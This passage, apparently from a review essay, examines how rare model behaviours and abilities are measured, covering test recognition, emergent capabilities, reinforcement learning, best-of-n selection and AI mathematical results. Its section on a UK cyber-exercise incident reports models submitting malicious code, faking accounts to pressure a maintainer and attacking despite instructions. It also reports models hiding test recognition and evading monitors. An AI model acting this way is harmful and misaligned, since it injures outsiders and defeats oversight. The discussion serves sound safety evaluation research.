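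The sample also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, programs that call the model directly, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Recorded conversations cannot cover abilities that first appear in the new model.

AI agents are harder to simulate because each action changes the files or websites that the next one depends on. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate tool responses for about 120,000 recorded coding tasks from inside OpenAI. When this model could consult the original run, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only network services, a judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected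 from guessing. Without these aids, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulated runs look realistic, but not that they reproduce the rate of very rare actions.

### When a model recognises the test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even a very large test would underestimate how often it misbehaves in deployment. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from standard test suites as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions, compared with 5.4% of transcripts from real use. For simulated deployments, all three of their measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real use.

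In ordinary use, GPT-5.2 wrote in its private reasoning that it might be in an alignment test (a check of whether a model behaves as intended) in 0.018% of cases. In two groups of actual alignment tests, it did so in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases. So a model that could recognise the test usually did not mention it, and reading its reasoning does not reliably show whether recognition affected the result.

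### Replaying an attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise with real internet access 122 times, using several models. In ten runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious of these runs, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

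The event occurred in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. An event that common would appear in a handful of runs, so finding it required a test with the right conditions rather than a forecast of the far tail. Those conditions were a long, difficult task with internet access and the usual safeguards switched off.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious run in a simulation. They started just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. For each model, they ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no added clarifications to 16. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays even with 16 clarifications. When the summary also included a section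 telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% interval from about 2.5% to 31%).

These figures are conditional probabilities, like the later factors in splitting:

P(attack) = P(reaching the brink of an attack) × P(continuing from there)

The replays estimate only the second factor. A model that almost never comes that close could still have a low overall rate, and the study cannot show how often Mythos 5 would do so in ordinary use.

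When asked directly in the same situation, Mythos 5 often said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the work. Five other models showed the same mismatch between what they said and what they did. A forecast based on multiple-choice questions, such as those Jones and colleagues used, could therefore underestimate how often a model acts badly. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that monitoring may also be unreliable. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate, so a monitor would probably not have flagged them, and the incident would have been counted as harmless when the rate was measured.

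To see how far the problem extended, they also wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an outsider to solve a hacking exercise. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
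| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The 3/n bound would put the rate for Opus 5.5 below 1%. But its 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, so if the scenario largely decides the outcome, the limit for a new scenario is nearer 3%. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because three quarters of its runs ended early when it reached its context limit. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles when they did not attack, so both might attack more often where attacking is easier.

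UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the institute's tests of the model before its public release. The model carried out such attacks in 32% of the scenarios. This was an early warning, but we can't convert that figure into a rate among real users because the scenarios were designed to tempt the model. GPT-6 Astra also correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real.

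Models also sometimes mistake real situations for simulated ones. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite the system card OpenAI published with GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026, which reports signs that the model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal use. A model's belief that nothing is real therefore doesn't guarantee that its behaviour would be harmless outside a test.

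A model may suspect that its own conduct is being tested, which is different from suspecting a simulation and would tend to make it behave better. This suspicion appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's scenario runs, but much more often in those of the newer Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the fall from 60% to almost zero came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

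## Do new capabilities come from the tail of earlier models?

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly when developers make a language model larger or train it further. One explanation is that the earlier model could already succeed, but too rarely for an ordinary test to detect. If so, developers could anticipate new capabilities by measuring the tail of the current model's output distribution.

### Why a probability above zero is not enough

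In one sense, the hypothesis is true of every model. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, point out that the function that turns a model's scores into token probabilities never gives exactly zero. Without truncation, a model therefore assigns a positive probability to every text within its length limit, including correct proofs of theorems far beyond its ability. A program that picks tokens uniformly at random does too, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular 100-token proof on average once in 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts.

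The hypothesis is meaningful only if the earlier model's success rate is high enough to show up in a feasible number of attempts and higher than guessing would achieve. The answers to AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random will "solve" 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts at each. Guessing may also explain some of the 57% of MATH problems that the tiny Pythia-160M solved within 10,000 attempts. A working program is far harder to guess, so a success rate of one in 1,000 on a programming problem is better evidence of ability.

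### Success rates that grow with size

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured tiny success rates with a method called PassUntil. It draws answers to a problem until one or two are correct, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of draws, with a limit of about 100,000 draws. They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. In the smaller models, they found success rates of around 10⁻⁵ that rose steadily with size, roughly as

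success rate ≈ exp(−c · N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants. As an example, suppose that the logarithm of the success rate halves with every tenfold increase in size, which corresponds to an α of about 0.3.

| Parameters | Success rate | Average score on a 100-question test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 100 million | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 1 billion | 5.6% | 5.6 |
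| 10 billion | 24% | 24 |

With one attempt per question, the two smaller models would usually both score zero, and the ability would seem to appear at a billion parameters.

Hu and colleagues used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rates of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. On one set of programming problems, they predicted 5.987% and measured 5.990%. That relative error of 0.05% was the smallest of four, and the others were 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. The extrapolation was short, since the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest.

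PassUntil also overestimates very small success rates. If a problem's true rate is one in 10,000 and sampling stops at the first success, the estimate is about nine times too high on average, because an occasional early success produces a very large estimate. The predicted and measured rates share this bias, so comparing them does not reveal it. The method is unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides small improvements.

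On five of eight tasks that involved copying unusual patterns from the prompt, success rose faster with model size than the formula allows. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 draws. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that the best one determines its success rate. A mechanism that improves quickly with size could contribute almost nothing in small models but determine the success rate in larger ones. In that case, a small model's tail would reflect a different mechanism from the one that matters in larger models, and a forecast based on it would be too low. Their only evidence is that a curve with two mechanisms fits the data better.

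Later researchers have looked for other early signs of new abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes simpler "proxy" tasks on which small models' results correlate with later performance on the real task. Snell and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on the task of interest and found that the ability then appeared in smaller models. Extra training can therefore reveal an ability even if it appears too rarely in a model's outputs to find by sampling.

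### Jumps caused by luck in training

A jump can also come from random variation between training runs. Zhao and colleagues ran addition experiments with 200 seeds at each model size, and the runs fell into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group. Highly successful runs first appeared in models with three layers. In deeper models, the share of runs with an accuracy above 20% rose gradually, but the most common accuracy jumped from low to high.

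Researchers usually train only one model of each size. If one run falls in the low-scoring group and the next size up falls in the high-scoring group, the graph shows a jump, even though the chance of success changed only a little. On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose results jumped with size and another whose results rose almost in a straight line.

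The experiments with partly reset Qwen models showed a similar shift. When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the training text, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter copies scored near zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around the level of random guessing or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level in every run at 10%.

Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, in which an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the model's loss on the correct answers, which changes smoothly, and still found two groups.

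In these cases, sampling more answers from a failed training run may not reveal the missing ability. Zhao and colleagues also trained small models to turn statements into questions, which requires moving the correct verb to the front. Most six-layer models scored 100% on sentences that tested the rule, but some scored 0% because they had learned a simpler, incorrect rule. These models consistently apply the wrong rule rather than occasionally applying the correct one, but a different training run could have produced a model that gets every sentence right.

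### What reinforcement learning can amplify

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, and raises the probability of the kinds of answers that pass. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works poorly when successes are very rare. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer's training signal depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. If every answer fails, all the signals are zero, and the model can improve on that problem only through what it learns from other problems. With groups of eight and a success rate of one in 10,000, only about one group in 1,250 contains a correct answer.

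The usual objective, as Wu and colleagues write it, rewards correct answers and may also penalise the model for moving away from its original output distribution. With that penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every problem. If the factor is 1,000, a success rate of 1% becomes 91%, a rate of one in 100,000 becomes 1%, and a rate of one in a billion becomes one in a million. The model would then solve the first problem reliably, but the third would still appear impossible.

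This ideal model would never do worse than the original, however many attempts each had. If real training makes some problems harder to solve, the cause must be something the calculation leaves out, such as learning from a limited number of samples.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. On a 2024 AIME test, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained models solved.

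Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that longer training does expand what a model can solve. Their method, ProRL, includes several measures to keep the model exploring new answers. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, then compared the ProRL models with the 1.5-billion-parameter model they were trained from. This comparison used far more attempts than Yue and colleagues had.

| Test | Attempts per problem | Solved by starting model | Solved by ProRL model |
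|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard version | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Graph colouring, hard version | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Across the mathematics, science, coding and factual benchmarks, the second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model did. Longer training therefore added fewer solved problems than it removed, at least with these numbers of attempts.

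Part of any improvement may come from learning how to format answers. The starting model often gave the right answer to a puzzle in a form that the checking program rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters. The ProRL model had trained on this collection of puzzles and usually followed the expected format. Wu and colleagues changed the prompts and the checking program to accept more formats before they compared the two models.

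### Are the base model's successes real?

With many attempts, a model can also solve problems by guessing. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested a model on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. The untrained model solved all of them within 8,192 attempts, but random guessing among the 30 values would solve 97% within 100 attempts. They therefore propose measuring the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of these shares over all values of τ. For 8,192 attempts, 95% of the weight falls on values of τ below about 0.04%, so pass@k counts even problems that the model solves very rarely.

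The untrained model looks much weaker by the new measure. Across five kinds of mathematics problem, it solved 15% of problems on at least a fifth of attempts, but only 1% on at least four fifths of attempts. After a standard form of reinforcement learning, these shares rose to 23% and 12%.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an answer as correct only if its reasoning is also correct. By this standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had checked only the final answer and found that the same base model overtook the same trained model with enough attempts.

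But guessing does not explain all of the base models' correct answers. Yue and colleagues read a base model's correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. They also saw base models catch up on programming problems, where guessing is harder because an answer must pass a set of tests. Wu and colleagues' counts for the first version of ProRL still suggest that guessing accounts for some of the difference. On programming benchmarks, the trained model gained 16 problems and lost 37, about two losses per gain. On the other benchmarks, where guessing is easier, it gained 20 and lost 126, about six losses per gain.

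Using fewer attempts reduces guessing but makes rare abilities harder to detect. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts to limit guessing. A model with a success rate of one in 1,000 would solve a problem within 32 attempts only 3% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats a fall in the share solved within 256 attempts as a loss of reachable problems, but a model with the same one-in-1,000 success rate would solve a problem within 256 attempts only 23% of the time. A problem the model no longer solves may have become impossible for it, or may just need a thousand attempts instead of a hundred.

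### New abilities from old steps

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, partly because they test different tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised its success rate on one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. These shares match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

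Across five models, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts by only 0.5 percentage points on average. They then gave the model a few worked solutions, written by a stronger model, to problems at the edge of its ability before reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share was 9.8 points above the base model's. The worked solutions supplied correct reasoning that the model almost never produced by itself, so the gain did not come from reinforcement learning alone.

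Training on written solutions, even without reinforcement learning, can increase the number of problems a model solves when it is given many attempts. Wu and colleagues trained the same model separately with each method on the same problems. On one mathematics benchmark, the original model solved 63% of the problems within 256 attempts. The version trained to imitate written solutions solved 67%, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 55%, although the latter did better on a single attempt.

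Evidence for new abilities is stronger when a model can use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of its training, the trained model gained three and lost three.

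*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent, whose best result in two attempts was better than its base model's best in 16. The agent needs far fewer attempts to do well, but 16 attempts are too few to show whether the base model could ever find the same answers.

Zhai and colleagues also found that training mostly made the model favour strategies it already had. This can still give the model a new ability when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently. It would complete the task once in 10 billion attempts on average. If training raises the success rate of each step to 80%, it completes the task about 11% of the time. The original model already produced each correct step fairly often, but finding the complete solution by sampling would have been impractical. Wu and colleagues suggest that something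 similar may explain why ProRL kept its lead on some puzzles.

In such cases, success rates on the individual steps are better early evidence of a coming capability than the success rate on the whole task, which is too small to measure. Most of these comparisons used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the balance between amplified and new abilities could differ in the largest models.

### Does safety training remove harmful answers?

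Even very rare harmful answers can matter in a large deployment, so it is important to know whether safety training removes them from the output distribution or only makes them rarer.

The calculation for reinforcement learning also applies when training makes an answer less likely. If training penalises both harmful answers and any move away from the original model, the ideal solution divides the odds of a harmful answer by a fixed factor. With a factor of a million, a request that used to get a harmful answer half the time would get one about once in a million draws. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, the probability could fall further, but it would reach zero only if the sampling software truncated the distribution.

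Rare harmful answers are also hard to train against. If a prompt has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, 1,000 training samples from that prompt will contain none 99.9% of the time, so there is nothing to penalise. Training on other prompts may still lower the probability, but it gives no direct evidence of whether it has.

Measurements suggest that safety training often leaves harmful answers in the tail. Angell and colleagues sampled safety-trained models 10,000 times per request and still got harmful answers to many of the requests. The other requests may only have had lower rates of harmful answers. Because these results describe models after safety training, we can't use them to determine how much the training reduced the probability of a harmful answer. That would require testing the same model before and after training, with the same prompts, grader and sampling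 settings.

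## When does drawing more outputs produce original work?

A brilliant answer is useful only if someone picks it out from the rest, whereas a dangerous one can do harm even if nobody is looking for it. The simplest way to look for a brilliant answer is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores each and keeps the highest-scoring one. How well this works depends on the shape of the tail and on whether a high score indicates a good output.

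### How fast does the best output improve?

The best of n draws is typically close to the level x that one draw in n exceeds, so we can estimate it by solving S(x) = 1/n. For an exponential tail with S(x) = e^(−x), the answer is ln n. For a power law with S(x) = x^(−α), it is n^(1/α). For a bell curve, it is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Tails that fall as e^(−x^θ) with θ below 1 lie between the exponential and the power law. For these, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives an upper limit on the average best score that grows as (ln n)^(1/θ).

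| Tail | 100 draws | 10,000 draws | 1 million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Exponential | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Between the two, θ = 0.5 | 21 | 85 | 191 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each row uses different units, so only the growth along each row matters. Going from 100 draws to a million multiplies the best score by 1.7 under the normal curve, 3 under the exponential, 9 under the intermediate tail and 100 under the power law.

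The normal figures are slightly too high. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) includes the formula's next term, which lowers 3.0 to 2.4 and 5.3 to 4.8. In simulations for *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), the Gumbel shape already described the best of n normal scores well at n = 32.

If output scores follow a bell curve, raising the typical best score from 3 to 4 standard deviations above the mean multiplies the number of draws needed by about 43. Going from 4 to 5 multiplies it by about 110, and from 5 to 6 by about 290. Under a power law with exponent 2, doubling the best score always takes four times as many draws. Someone who has seen a few hundred outputs will rarely know which case applies, and in either case a score with a fixed maximum cannot keep growing.

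### Choosing by an imperfect score

A mathematical proof can be written in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts only valid proofs, so one correct proof among 10,000 attempts is enough. Programs are almost as convenient to check because we can run them on test cases, although a faulty program sometimes passes. Essays and research ideas have no such check, so a person has to rate them, or a reward model has to predict a person's rating.

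Suppose quality and rating error both follow bell curves, and the error has three times the variance of quality. The highest-rated of a million outputs is then about 2.4 standard deviations above average in quality. With perfect ratings, the best of about 80 outputs would be just as good.

More draws still help in this example, but they stop helping with some other kinds of error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as the sum of true quality and an independent error. They prove that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. This is because a very high score then almost always belongs to an ordinary output with a very large error. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit,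 the average quality of outputs above the threshold rises without limit.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens when quality does have an upper limit, as when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose that 10% of answers are correct and that a correct answer gets one extra point before the error is added. The table shows what share of the answers with a given score are correct, for three kinds of error with the same variance. The Laplace distribution has an exponential tail on each side.

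| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error, tail exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 45% | 50% |
| 2 | 69% | 45% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 45% | 21% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 45% | 14% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 45% | 10% |

To reach the same score, a wrong answer needs one more point of error than a correct one. Under the normal curve, that extra point becomes increasingly unlikely as the score rises. Under the Laplace distribution, it always makes the error about 7.4 times less likely, so accuracy levels off. Under Student's t, it barely changes the likelihood once the error is huge, so best-of-n sampling has an ideal number of draws, beyond which accuracy falls back towards 10%.

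Heavy-tailed scores cause a related problem in reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its original output distribution. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with almost no penalty by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous scores.

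If scores follow a power law with exponent 3, starting at 1, raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 1,000 doubles the average from 1.5 to 3, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. If scores are exponential, raising that chance to one in 1,000 also doubles the average, but the KL divergence is more than 70 times as large. The higher scores do not necessarily reflect better outputs.

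### What reward models do in practice

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although the larger model's distribution on random strings was ambiguous. A directed search for strings with very high scores found nothing extreme. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but 16,000 texts are too few to show much about scores that occur once in a million.

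Light-tailed errors can also mislead if they depend on quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably do. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that optimising hard against small reward models eventually lowered true quality, which independent, light-tailed errors would not explain. Gui and colleagues proved that if errors are normal but vary most among the worst outputs, choosing the highest-scoring output from a large enough sample selects one of the worst, because their scores are the most spread out.

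Yano and colleagues estimate when this reversal happens if correct and wrong answers each have normally distributed scores. Let correct answers have the higher mean score, by an amount d, and wrong answers the larger standard deviation, by an amount s. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one after roughly

n ≈ exp(d² / (2s²))

draws. With d = 1 and s = 0.3, that is about 260 draws. With s = 0.2, it is about 270,000. A small mistake in estimating the spread of the scores can therefore change the forecast a thousandfold.

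Gui and colleagues looked for reversals in public data covering 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scored of 32 programs was 17 percentage points less accurate than choosing one at random. Starling-7B, from the same family as the larger model that Kwa and colleagues studied, did almost as badly. Running the programs on test cases would have avoided much of this loss of accuracy.

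In a separate experiment with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, Gui and colleagues found no reliable decline when the reward models saw both question and answer. A decline could still appear at 100,000 draws. If the highest-scoring 0.001% of answers were all wrong, they would lower the accuracy of best-of-32 sampling by at most 0.03 percentage points, but could lower the accuracy of best-of-100,000 sampling by up to 63 points.

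### How many attempts does a discovery take?

For problems with a reliable checker, the main uncertainty is how rare success is, and measuring that requires counting failures. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in a 2026 lecture that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, addressed this by choosing 68 open conjectures in advance, most of them by Paul Erdős. For each conjecture, a model had one attempt and a budget of $300 to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, while two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Claude Fable settled none.

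Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, it settled five conjectures.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

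The model solved two of these problems every time it tried, so those solutions hardly came from the tail of its output distribution, even though no mathematician had solved either problem before. Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, took more luck or a larger budget.

The model also made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 other conjectures, with two to five attempts at each. If every conjecture had the same chance of success, that chance would be below about 2% per attempt. But the table shows that the chances differ widely between problems, and three failures on a single conjecture are consistent with a success rate as high as 63%. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

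Reports on larger projects give the number of problems tried, but usually not the number of attempts per problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of new results, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model had worked on about 4,000 open problems and made progress on 372, fully solving 63% of those.

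AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searched for faster ways to multiply matrices of 54 different sizes. It improved on the best known method for 14 sizes and matched it for 38, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom also describe an earlier project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose agent worked on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems.

| Project | Problems tried | New results | Share |
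|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | about 234 full solutions | 6% |
| AlphaEvolve, matrix multiplication | 54 | 14 improvements | 26% |

These shares depend on the choice of problems as much as on the models. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures because they were difficult and interesting, whereas Tsoukalas and colleagues used whatever statements volunteers had already formalised. The shares are also rates per problem, and we cannot convert OpenAI's 6% into a probability per prompt because, as Leech and colleagues point out, OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its proofs.

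Some announcements include only successes. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade. Each solution took less than $2,000 of computation. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The announcement would look the same whether the model had solved ten problems out of ten or ten out of 1,000, though these success rates would imply very different models.

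The most famous results are single events. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had launched agents on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, and that this proof arrived after about 88 hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports 10,000 agents. Agents that build on each other's work are not separate attempts, so this result does not imply a success rate of one in 10,000.

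In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that several independent checkers accepted it. Because a person and a model worked on the proof together, we cannot treat it as the best of a number of outputs the model produced unaided.

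### Searching with feedback

Most of these discoveries came from searches that used information from failed attempts, which best-of-n sampling discards. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, another program scores the results, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. This method suits finding objects with measurable properties, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes as the system's main purpose.

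Feedback can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. In the earlier example of a ten-step task with a 10% chance of success at each step, the model needs 10 billion attempts on average to produce a complete solution. If a checker can confirm each step before the model moves on, it needs about 100 draws, ten per step. The output distribution for the original prompt is the same in both cases, so a discovery made with step-by-step checking is little evidence of how often the model would have succeeded in one attempt.

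Anthropic reports that in the summer of 2026, a staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. They found a proof that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from the previous record of 41.6%, but they did not prove the hypothesis itself. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

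The breakthrough came from the second session, which explored its ideas much further and tested them as it went, so the first session's 650 failures were a poor guide to its chances. If those failures were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate of a single idea below about 0.5%, but that bound applies only to ideas drawn in the same way.

Other searches changed the distribution in different ways. The First Proof project set research problems that their contributors had solved but not published. OpenAI estimated that its model had solved at least five of them. However, the model was still in training during the attempts, and staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising. When Anthropic's Mythos model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, the key idea came from two agents working together. The HAWK project took about 60 hours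 and $100,000 of computation, according to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*.

### Are the outputs different enough?

A Lean checker can verify that a proof is correct, but not that it is original. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous open problem may yield to a small change in a known method, and that experts can need time to tell such a change from a significant new idea. Drawing more outputs sometimes produced new ideas and sometimes repeated earlier ones. After a first look, they judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, the four proofs of problem 126 also used three, and the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

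Repetition may be a bigger obstacle in open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar responses to open-ended prompts, whether one model answers repeatedly or different models answer. In its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into only two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They labelled each response by what it compared time to, but neither the labels nor several statistical methods supported the two clusters. They also criticise the baseline, the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this, but much of the original effect came from answering the same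 prompt. Changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, which weakens the original paper's conclusion that only changes in training can solve the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

A model whose typical responses are very similar could still produce a few original ones. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is original and the rest are nearly identical. Only about one pair of responses in 5,000 would include an original, so the average similarity would be almost the same as if there were none. Yet 100,000 draws would contain about ten originals. A model with more varied responses could produce none if its responses differ only in wording.

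To learn about originality in the tail, researchers would have to rate very large numbers of outputs, and errors in the ratings would distort the result. If the rating error varies as much as quality itself and both follow bell curves, an output whose rating is in the top one in 10,000 would typically be only about as good as the top one in 230. Careful ratings also take a lot of expert time. In the second round of First Proof, 30 experts assessed 39 submissions for correctness, novelty and exposition, with two or three referees for each submission. Judging 10,000 outputs the same way would take 20,000 to 30,000 expert reviews, and on average only one of those outputs would be of one-in-10,000 quality.
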